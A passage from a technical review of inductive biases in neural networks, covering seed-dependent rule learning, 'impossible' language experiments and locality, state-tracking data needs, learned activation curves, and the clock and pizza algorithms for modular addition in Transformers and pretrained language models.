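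In the tense reinflection task, the team varied the share of centre-embedded sentences while keeping the total number of sentences fixed. At 5%, most runs scored below chance on right-branching test sentences and near chance on centre-embedded ones. By 50%, most runs succeeded on both.

Many runs trained on mixtures of the two kinds of sentence never settled. Their accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect, but their accuracy on test questions swung up and down during training. The team measured this instability as the average change in test accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. The runs that did settle ended at either 0% or 100% test accuracy, whatever the mixture. When the mixture included only a small share of one kind of sentence, some seeds could learn the linear rule and others the hierarchical one.

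Whether a run settled on a rule at all depended on diversity, which Qin and colleagues define as the number of different syntax trees in the data. They varied this number among 50,000 centre-embedded copying examples:

- With fewer than 5 trees, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had already seen.
- With 5 to 20 trees, training was unstable.
- With at least 50 trees, models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

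The same pattern appeared when 99% of the copying examples were right-branching, except that high diversity led to the linear rule. Diversity therefore makes a model more likely to adopt a general rule, and the most common type of sentence determines which rule it adopts.

Adding more sentences of the same kinds does not make up for a lack of variety. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) studies a related task in which phrases such as "on a mat" modify only objects during training but modify subjects in the test. Adding 60% more training sentences of the original kinds barely changed accuracy, which went from 2.1% to 1.7%.

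### Two outcomes behind one average

Averaging over seeds can hide that some runs learn one rule and some the other. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained models on question formation for 600,000 steps, with 80 seeds per configuration. The average test score jumped as the share of sentences favouring the hierarchical rule rose to 10%, but the scores of individual runs fell into two clusters, one at 0% and the other between 80% and 100%. Even when all the copying examples favoured the hierarchical rule, some runs learned the linear rule.

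The clusters differed with depth. When 90% of the copying examples favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%, so most of them applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, while some scored 0%. An average can hide this difference. If 70 of 100 six-layer runs scored 100% and the rest scored 0%, their average would be 70%, the same as for 100 three-layer runs that each scored 70%, but only the six-layer models would have learned consistent rules. The 76% average that Ahuja and colleagues reported for language models likewise includes some runs at 100%, so it does not describe a typical network.

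Testing only a few seeds can also make a bias look stronger than it is. If 70% of seeds lead to the hierarchical rule, five independent runs will all learn it about one time in six, and an experimenter could easily conclude that training always produces it. To estimate the strength of a bias, researchers need enough seeds to measure the share that learns each rule.

Similar clusters appear in tasks other than grammar. Zhao and colleagues trained Transformers of various sizes, using 200 seeds per size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs could add the longer numbers and others failed. They also took a pretrained language model with half a billion parameters, randomized its last attention layer and output layer, and continued training it on a mix in which 10% of the data came from a multiple-choice test. Some of the 80 runs scored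 near 0% because they did not produce answers in the required format, while the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, all runs scored around 25% or higher.

Two clusters also appeared when the team measured the loss on the test questions, so the split is not just a product of scoring answers as right or wrong. The ordinary training loss, however, formed one smooth cluster.

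### What the design isolates

Since the training questions favour neither rule, a network's preference must come from the rest of the training setup, including the other sentences in the data. The experiment therefore measures the bias of the whole setup, not just that of the Transformer architecture. Changing the architecture, objective or data while keeping the other two fixed can change which rule a network learns or how reliably it learns it.

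In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) tested how architecture affects which rule is learned. They trained small Transformer language models, some standard and some with a stack in place of the attention in one layer. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits phrases nested inside phrases. For questions, the standard Transformer favored the hierarchical rule when scored on the first word but the linear rule when scored on the whole sentence. The version with the best type of stack favored the hierarchical rule by both measures and produced the entire correct question 32% of the time, compared with about 0% in most earlier work. On a variant of tense reinflection, both versions still favored the linear rule. Which rule a network appears to have learned can therefore depend on the task and the scoring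 as well as the architecture.

The design also assumes that the training data fit both rules and that a network would learn one of the two. DuSell and Cotterell found a flaw of this kind in an existing test on German passive sentences. The linear rule moves the second noun, which always had the form of a direct object in training but had a different grammatical case in the test sentences. A network could therefore fail to give the linear answer because of the noun's form, even if it had no preference for hierarchical structure.

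Artificial grammars also separate the rules more cleanly than ordinary text does. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, used an automatic parser to remove Wikipedia sentences that favour the hierarchical rule for verb agreement. They trained a small GPT-2 model, an early type of Transformer language model, in two stages of 50 million tokens, each repeated eight times. The second stage was always in English, with the Transformer layers frozen. When both stages lacked sentences favouring the hierarchical rule, accuracy on the main agreement test was 51% to 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

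Restoring informative sentences to the first stage of training raised accuracy from 56% to 61.5% when that stage was in English. The gain was only 1.7 percentage points when the first stage was in German and 0.5 when it was in Japanese. With English in both stages but no shared tokens, the gain shrank to 0.8 points. At this scale, the model's biases did not lead it to learn the hierarchical rule, and what it learned from one set of sentences hardly carried over to another without shared vocabulary.

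## Comparing how easily different languages and tasks are learned

Inductive biases also affect how quickly a network learns. If two datasets are equally complex and a network learns one faster or from fewer examples, its biases suit that dataset better. This test doesn't need ambiguous data, and researchers can apply it to whole languages. The hard part is making the datasets equally complex.

For language models, the usual measure of success is perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it had to guess among 20 equally likely ones. The logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy loss, which has two parts:

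cross-entropy = entropy of the language + KL divergence.

The entropy is the unpredictability of the language itself, and no model's cross-entropy can be lower. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, so only this part depends on how well the model has learned the language.

Randomly shuffling the words in each sentence raises even a perfect model's perplexity. Ten different words have about 3.6 million possible orders, so if only one of these made sense in English, shuffling would multiply the perplexity by about 4.5. High perplexity on the shuffled language is therefore no evidence of a bias. Rearranging each sentence by a rule leaves the entropy unchanged if the rule keeps the sentence's length and anyone who knows the rule can recover the original.

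### "Impossible" languages

In a 2023 newspaper essay, Chomsky and two co-authors called language models "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They meant that models learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as they learn real ones. In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim by altering about 100 million words of English, roughly the amount available to a child. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each altered language, with five seeds per language.

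Models trained on unaltered English, or on a version very close to it, had the lowest perplexity in every comparison. Random shuffles gave the highest perplexity, followed by fixed shuffles, in which all sentences of the same length have their tokens rearranged in the same way. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, reran the comparison and give exact values:

| Alteration | "She reads old books at night" becomes | Rise in GPT-2's perplexity |
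|---|---|---|
| Full reversal | night at books old reads she | 1% |
| Every other token first, then the rest | she old at reads books night | 30% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | old she night reads at books (for example) | 58% |
| New random shuffle for each sentence | any order | 84% |

Kallini and colleagues also created languages with a counting rule, in which a marker showing whether a verb is singular or plural came four tokens or four words after the verb instead of directly after it. Overall perplexity hardly changed, so they measured how well the models predicted the marker itself. Predictions were best when the marker followed the verb directly and tended to be worst when the model had to count words. They also swapped internal activity between sentences with singular and plural subjects, and found that all three kinds of model carried the subject's number forward in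 the same way. The models trained with the marker directly after the verb learned to do this earliest.

### Do the results hold for other languages?

In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and on six altered versions of each. The real language had the lower average perplexity during training in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what would be expected by chance. Perplexity also varied much more between languages than between versions of the same language.

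The real language's 28 wins include comparisons with both mild and drastic alterations. It won only two of nine comparisons with full reversal and two of nine with a swap of just the first and third tokens, but eight of nine with neighbouring tokens swapped throughout the sentence. It won only 16 of 27 comparisons with the other three alterations, which include a fixed shuffle of the whole sentence, so mild alterations do not fully explain the result.

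The training setups also differed. Ziv and colleagues split text at spaces instead of into pieces of words, and they omitted warm-up, a gradual increase in the size of training steps at the start. Kallini and colleagues had tried three warm-up lengths and found the same ranking each time, but they had not tried training without warm-up. Ziv and colleagues accept that such choices could have reversed their result, but they argue that a preference this fragile cannot explain why human languages are the way they are. Such fragility may mean that a Transformer's bias depends on the whole training setup.

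*Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that models tend to learn real languages better than impossible ones but perplexity does not separate the two groups. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English with its tokens shuffled in groups of three. This comparison is hard to interpret because languages can differ in entropy per token even when the texts have the same content.

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) argues that the impossible languages that are hard for models to learn are simply more complex or random. Random shuffles leave no word order to learn. A fixed shuffle uses a different arbitrary order for each sentence length, so a model has to learn many languages at once, which would be hard for any learner. Several other impossible languages were almost as easy to learn as English, and Bowers and Mitchell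 take this as evidence that language models lack human biases.

Their objection is right about random shuffles, which raise the entropy. A fixed shuffle does not, but its rule takes much longer to state, so it is more complex in another sense. Moving every other token to the front is a better test because its rule is about as short as the rule for reversal, and neither changes the entropy. Moving every other token still raised GPT-2's perplexity by 30%, while reversal raised it by 1%, so neither randomness nor the length of the rule explains the difference.

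### A preference for nearby information

Kallini and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 has a bias towards information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together. Reversing a sentence keeps neighbouring words together, while moving every other token to the front separates them.

In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) quantified this idea with m-local entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol given only the previous m − 1 symbols. They altered a corpus of about 5 million tokens of English using only reversible, length-preserving rules, so the total entropy stayed the same. With m = 3, local entropy was 4.3 for English, 4.4 for reversed English, 5.1 for English with every other token moved to the front, and 5.7 for fixed shuffles. The perplexities in the table follow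 the same order.

Across 124 versions of the corpus, 4-local entropy accounted for about 92% of the variation in Transformers' loss. The figure for LSTMs was almost the same, so the bias toward low local entropy is not specific to Transformers. Both architectures also did worse on artificial languages with higher local entropy. These results are correlations, and alterations that raise local entropy may also change other properties that affect learning.

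In a more controlled experiment, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026, *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*) found an effect on learning speed but not on final performance. They built sequences from groups of three symbols, in which the first is random and determines the other two. In the control language, the groups follow one another. In the other version, several sequences are interleaved, so "a b c" and "d e f" become "a d b e c f". With k + 1 sequences, the nearest useful symbol is always k + 1 places back. The two versions have the same entropy because they contain the same symbols in a different order.

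GPT-2 came within 1% of the lowest possible loss on every language, for k from 1 to 8. But it learned the alternating versions more slowly, and the delay generally grew with k. On natural text, models may run out of data before they catch up, which could explain some of the higher final losses that Someya and colleagues found.

Locality in a Transformer needs explaining, because attention can reach every earlier token directly. Kallini and colleagues attribute it to next-token prediction. McInnerney and colleagues found some support for this in DeBERTa, a Transformer that fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides. DeBERTa learned the alternating languages as easily as the controls. However, it also encodes positions differently, so the training objective may not explain this result.

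Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, studied smaller departures from natural language. Languages that put the verb before the object, like English, overwhelmingly have prepositions, while languages that put it last, like Japanese, tend to have postpositions. They changed one word-order feature of this kind at a time in both English and Japanese, so a general preference for the word order of either language could not explain slower learning in both. Models often learned the altered versions more slowly but ended with similar performance on some measures. Errors in the altered text may have contributed, since human checks of the English version found that between 59% and 96% of the changes were correct, depending on the feature.

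### What the dispute means for Transformers

Much of the dispute is about whether language models provide any evidence about human learning. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose identifying models' biases from both their successes and their failures, then changing the models to learn more like humans. For example, limiting a model's memory might strengthen its preference for local information.

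Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply to Bowers and Mitchell that every altered language in the original study was harder to learn than English. They describe the models' biases as soft constraints, which can favour human languages without ruling out others. People may also be able to learn "impossible" languages, since participants in one experiment learned an "impossible" variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Futrell and Mahowald list low sensitivity, along with locality, as a bias that suits language.

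Larger models may have a weaker preference for natural languages over impossible ones. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models and found that a fixed shuffle raised perplexity by 58% in GPT-2 but only 17% in a model with 14 billion parameters. They conclude that large models can master impossible languages. But the larger model also had a much lower perplexity on ordinary English, 2.5 compared with 23.2 for GPT-2. As a share of the loss on English, the extra loss from shuffling was similar, about 15% for GPT-2 and 17% for the larger model. Size was also not the only difference between the models, since they had been pretrained on different amounts of ordinary text.

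### How much data state tracking requires

Experimenters can avoid the problem of equal complexity by giving the same data to different architectures. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues did this in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) for state tracking, in which a network updates a value as it reads a sequence. Their main task was to add a list of numbers and give the remainder after dividing by m. The running remainder has m possible values, and with m = 2 the task is PARITY.

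For each condition, they searched for the smallest training set that allowed at least one of 15 runs to reach near-zero loss on new sequences of the same lengths. The search took more than 200,000 training runs. The table gives the results for PARITY on strings of 2 to 10 bits.

| What the network outputs | Examples needed by Transformer | Examples needed by LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | 549 | 21 |
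| All running totals, after reading the whole string | 198 | 692 |
| The running total at each bit | 313 | 4 |

A Transformer trained on final answers needed more than a quarter of the 2,044 possible strings to learn the task. When lengths went up to 20, the Transformer did not learn it even with the largest training set, while the LSTM needed 64 examples.

More states widened the gap in absolute terms. When networks gave the running total at each position, the Transformer needed 313 examples with 2 states and about 191,000 with 20, while the LSTM needed 4 and 934. When the totals came after the whole input, as in a chain of thought, the Transformer needed fewer examples than the LSTM, about 3,800 compared with 409,000 for 20 states. An LSTM has to compress the whole input into one state vector before it starts writing, whereas a Transformer can look back at the input and at its own earlier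 steps.

Ebrahimi and colleagues trace these differences to what they call an induction bias. A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so what it learns from short sequences also helps with long ones. To test whether networks share what they learn across lengths, the team calculated

κ = (total examples needed to train a separate network for each length) / (examples needed to train one network on all lengths).

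A value above 1 means that learning one length helps with others. When adding up to 10 numbers modulo 5, LSTMs had values well above 1 except when they wrote the totals after the input. Transformers had values around or below 1 in every format, and only 0.28 with a chain of thought. In that format, a Transformer needed about 30 examples to learn sequences of exactly 10 numbers, but about 1,100 for a mixture of lengths from 2 to 10.

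The team concludes that Transformers learn largely separate solutions for different lengths. This would explain why they often fail on longer inputs, and the conditions with low κ were the ones where networks failed to generalize to longer sequences. But the number of examples needed is only indirect evidence about what happens inside a network. A number of examples also counted as enough if just one run out of 15 succeeded, so the figures do not describe a typical run.

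### Changing the non-linear functions

LSTMs and Transformers differ in many ways, so comparing them does not show which part of the design matters. The fitted curves of Teney and colleagues allow a narrower comparison, because they replace only the Transformer's main non-linear functions. An MLP computes

W′φ(Wx + b) + b′,

where x is the input vector, W and W′ are matrices of weights, and b and b′ are vectors that training also adjusts. The function φ is usually GeLU, a fixed curve that is near zero for very negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Teney and colleagues replaced it with a curve made of straight segments whose shape training can adjust. In attention, the standard weight between a query q and a key k is proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the length of these vectors, and softmax scales the weights so that they sum to 1. They replaced the exponential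 with φ′(q)·φ′(k), where φ′ is another adjustable curve.

Their method has two stages:

1. They train the weights and the curves together but on different examples, with perhaps 20% of the training data reserved for the curves. Several networks with different seeds share the same curves, eight in the case of algorithmic tasks. This discourages the curves from fitting one particular set of weights.
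2. They freeze the curves, discard the weights and train new networks from scratch, either on the same task or on another.

The modified networks learned nested arithmetic modulo 7 two to three times faster than standard Transformers, as they had with four-digit addition, although the standard Transformers' learning rate was already as high as stable training allowed. Their results also varied less between seeds. On nested arithmetic, the standard networks fitted the training data but made more mistakes on new problems than the modified ones. The frozen curves carry over information from the first stage, so these gains do not mean that the new design learns addition from less data overall.

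The gains carried over mostly between closely related algorithmic tasks, such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed order. A bias that suits one kind of arithmetic can hinder learning on other tasks.

On simple children's stories, the best modified designs improved next-token accuracy at 11 of 12 model sizes, usually by less than one percentage point and at most by 2.4. The gains were somewhat larger on code, and the designs transferred between code and English, so the two seem to benefit from similar biases.

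Most of the improvement on language came from replacing GeLU. Curves that started as GeLU moved to a better shape nearby, so GeLU is usually not a local optimum. Attention curves that started as equivalent to softmax hardly changed, which suggests that softmax is close to a local optimum. All the models were tiny compared with current language models, and Teney and colleagues caution that the effects of architecture may vanish with more data.

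## Reading the algorithm out of a trained network: modular addition

Researchers can also look for inductive biases in the algorithms that trained networks use. The best-studied case is addition modulo p, which gives the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For example, 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12, which is why a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. With p = 113, there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so researchers can check every one.

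### The clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer Transformer without layer normalisation on 30% of the pairs for p = 113, then worked out how it answered the rest. Each number was a separate token, so the setup did not specify that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

Training placed the numbers on circles. For a frequency k, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and the network stores cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding numbers modulo p then amounts to adding angles, because a full turn changes nothing. The network can find the sine and cosine of the summed angle by multiplication:

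cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

This last step is easy because cos(wc) and sin(wc) can be fixed weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

With one frequency, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong answer. At p = 113 the scores are 1 and cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, so a little noise could reverse the order. The highest-scoring wrong answers differ between frequencies, so adding the scores from several frequencies separates the correct answer from all the others. The network relied on five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the closest wrong answer about 2.6.

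### Testing the explanation

Finding waves in a network proves little, because a Fourier transform can rewrite any list of values as a sum of waves. The evidence is that this network needs only a few. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had substantial weight in the number vectors, and later parts of the network used five of these. A weighted sum of the five predicted score waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores.

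Nanda and colleagues then used ablation to test whether the network depended on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%, so the other components only added noise. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer equal probability.

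They also used the algorithm they had found to define two measures of how the network changed during training. This network grokked, reaching nearly 100% test accuracy only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Restricted loss is the error when only the five key frequencies are kept in the scores, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises when the network stops relying on memorised answers.

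| Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The algorithm was therefore forming long before test performance improved. But the measures require knowing the final frequencies, so researchers typically apply them to earlier checkpoints after training has finished, as Barez and colleagues note. This means the measures could not have been used to predict when this network would improve.

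### The pizza algorithm

The clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can help because its weights depend on the tokens and scale the values it moves. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave a Transformer constant attention weights, so that the attention layer could only add the vectors for the two numbers. The network still learned addition modulo 59 perfectly.

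It did so by working with the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, though they may be on opposite sides of it. The points nearest to each line form two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name "pizza". The line gives half the angle of the answer, so the network has to double it. Absolute values do this approximately:

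|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

They also remove the difference between opposite sides of the centre. An MLP can compute them easily with ReLU, a function that keeps positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle.

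With p = 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 51° apart. Both 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 equal 2 modulo 7. The midpoint of each pair lies at about 231°, and doubling this angle gives 463°, a full turn past 103°, which is the position of 2. But the midpoint of 4 and 5 is 0.90 of the way from the centre to the circle because they are neighbours, while the midpoint of 3 and 6 is only 0.22 of the way out because they are nearly opposite each other.

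| Sum | Clock score for 2 | Clock score for closest rival | Pizza score for 2 | Pizza score for closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 4 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 3 + 6 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The clock gives an equally clear answer for all four sums, while the pizza gives a much less clear answer for 3 + 6. Using several frequencies therefore has an extra benefit in a pizza network. At k = 2, the pizza's scaling factor is 0.90 for 3 + 6 and 0.62 for 4 + 5, so each frequency compensates on the sum where the other is weaker.

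Zhong and colleagues saw this dependence in the network with constant attention. Its accuracy fell to 32.8% when they kept only one circle in its number vectors, and was 91.4% when they kept three. A standard Transformer kept 100% accuracy with three. For each circle they isolated in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

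### Is there a bias against multiplication?

To find what decides between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions. They scored each network from 0 to 1 on how weakly the correct answer's score depended on a − b, with 1 meaning the least dependence. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. They also compared how the two number vectors influence the scores. The influences were 99% alike in the constant-attention network and 33% alike in the standard one.

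At a width of 128, networks with little learned attention behaved like pizzas and those with more behaved like clocks, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to become clocks. At width 1,024, the team obtained a pizza with fully learned attention after several tries. They suggest that networks without a bias towards multiplication are more likely to learn the pizza, which needs only absolute values.

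This is limited evidence of a bias against multiplication. Constant attention removes an easy way to multiply, so a network with constant attention may learn the pizza algorithm because of that restriction rather than a bias in training. The wide network that learned the pizza algorithm is stronger evidence because learned attention was available to it, but it is a single network. In another standard network, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually faded, so any bias toward the pizza algorithm can also be temporary.

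Another experiment by Zhong and colleagues suggests a different explanation. They removed attention and gave an MLP the two number vectors side by side instead of adding them. The MLP's scores generally depended little on a − b, even though it had no attention to multiply with. The researchers also proved that any symmetric sum of the sines and cosines of the two inputs contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), so adding the vectors before the first non-linear step is enough to produce the pizza's distinctive dependence on a − b. The results fit a more modest bias, in which training tends to build on whatever operations the architecture makes easy.

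The comparison also leaves out most of the networks. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circles as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer Transformers passed their strict test for circular number vectors. Between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers passed. In some of the others, the number vectors lay along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the team did not work out those networks' algorithms in detail.

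### How the MLP doubles an angle

Nanda and colleagues described what went into and came out of the MLP but not how its neurons produced the result. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained this step for Transformers with constant attention. Each neuron i has a phase φᵢ, which shifts its wave. Apart from the factor that depends on a − b and a weight for each neuron, its contribution to the score of c is

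ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] × cos(wc + 2φᵢ).

The phase on the output side is twice the phase on the input side. If the neurons' phases are spread around the circle, the sum of their contributions approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(w(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. Its phase sets the rectangle's position, the formula sets its height, and the neuron's weights set its width. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| is the same calculation with only four neurons. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely used over a hundred for one frequency, and its errors were between 3% and 5%.

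They also used the weights alone to prove upper limits on the error, without trying every input. These limits were loose, between 48% and 70%, but low enough to confirm that the explanation captures part of what the MLP computes. To see whether other networks worked the same way, they trained 151 with different seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons. In the 100 networks without exceptions, the integration error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies they checked.

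One result did not fit the pizza account. In the main network, the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the final scores and the pizza formula only 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker wave in each neuron, usually at twice its main frequency. Its contribution is proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)).

In the example with p = 7, the factor −cos(w(a − b)) is 0.90 for 3 + 6 and −0.62 for 4 + 5. The extra wave strengthens the correct answer where the pizza method is weak and evens out the scores. A network can therefore add by the pizza method and still produce outputs that resemble those of the clock method.

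### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem makes it possible to replace a problem about a large modulus with several problems about smaller ones. Suppose an unknown number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that all leave the same remainder.

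In addition modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so a neuron that follows it responds equally to all multiples of 6, which form a coset. A prime modulus such as 67 has no smaller factors and therefore no such cosets, but a wave of frequency 11 still nearly repeats every six numbers. If its value at 0 is 1, its values at 6, 12 and 18 are about 0.996, 0.98 and 0.96. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers linked in this way an approximate coset.

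In the approximate Chinese remainder algorithm, neurons at each of several frequencies respond to approximate cosets that contain the answer. The output layer adds up these responses, and only the correct answer gets strong support at every frequency. This description leaves open whether the network multiplies sines or takes absolute values.

It does predict how many frequencies a network needs. With m frequencies chosen at random, the correct answer beats every rival by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

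m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough. Making the modulus ten times larger raises the requirement only to six. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

McCracken and colleagues tested MLPs and Transformers with one to four layers. In nearly all cases, the input to a first-layer neuron was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b. Across a wide range of settings, they could replace neurons with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. When the modulus had factors, networks often learned just one frequency that gave exact cosets, alongside others that did not, although the researchers had expected networks to use exact cosets in all such cases. When the modulus was 66, all the architectures favoured exact cosets to some extent.

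In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to all first-layer neurons that share a frequency. These inputs should form a filled disc in a pizza, and a circle in a clock that has already added the angles. They found the disc in both kinds of network, including a supposed clock that Zhong and colleagues had published. The neurons' phases also had very similar distributions in the two types, across more than 700 networks of each. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in practice. In standard Transformers, a few neurons did receive part of the summed angle, so attention seems to do a little of the multiplication.

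Whether two networks use the same algorithm thus depends on the level of description:

| What is compared | Clock and pizza networks |
|---|---|
| Answers | the same |
| General method of combining waves at a few frequencies | the same |
| Geometry of the inputs to the first MLP layer | nearly the same |
| Dependence of the scores on a − b | different on average, with some overlap |
| Individual weights | different |

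A claim about inductive bias has to specify its level of detail. There is strong evidence from several architectures that networks tend to solve modular addition with a small number of waves. The evidence is mixed on the finer question of whether they prefer the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. However, a broad description can make different networks look alike by omitting their differences. The approximate Chinese remainder algorithm is still informative as a broad description because it leads to predictions that could have failed, such as slow growth in the number of frequencies.

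### How pretrained language models add

The networks discussed so far learned only modular addition, whereas language models learn ordinary addition from text, along with everything else. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" carried out by particular neurons, rather than with a definite algorithm. For instance, one neuron might favour answers in the eighties and another answers ending in 5, so together they would favour 85.

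Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the same three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and reached a different conclusion. They gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and accuracy ranged from 77% to 98%. Inside the models, a number a was well described by

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

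The value a itself increases along a line while the waves trace circles, so together they form a kind of helix. The wave with T = 10 identifies the last digit, and the one with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

Activation patching showed that GPT-J uses this structure. Copying all the activity for the correct first number into a run with a different first number raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.3. Copying only the fitted helix raised it by up to 7.2, compared with 3.1 for a polynomial fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

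In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this process as the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices. Their evidence is therefore about how the model represents the numbers and their sum, and does not establish that the MLPs perform the multiplication that distinguishes the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm.

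The helix and the heuristics may also be two descriptions of some of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to every tenth number favours a particular last digit, so it can be both a heuristic and part of a wave. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves and lines, the model kept about 75% of its performance. An arbitrary collection of rules would not fit this well, but other rules could account for the rest. The helix explained Llama's behaviour less well than it explained the other two models', and it did worse than a general statistical summary of the activity on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5.

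Later work has found similar waves in more models. *Close enough?* (2026) describes research by Štefánik and colleagues in which different families of language models shared wave-like representations of numbers, and the accuracy of their arithmetic depended on how closely the representation of the answer followed that form. It also describes evidence that models use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a three-digit number is a single token. Base 10 seems to matter even for tasks that suit a clock with another modulus, since *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

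Pretrained models can share representations for reasons other than the Transformer architecture. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), waves are universal in the number representations of language models, but in models trained from scratch on addition, the tokeniser determines whether they emerge. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation a model learns depends on the optimiser.

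## Watching memorisation and general algorithms compete during training

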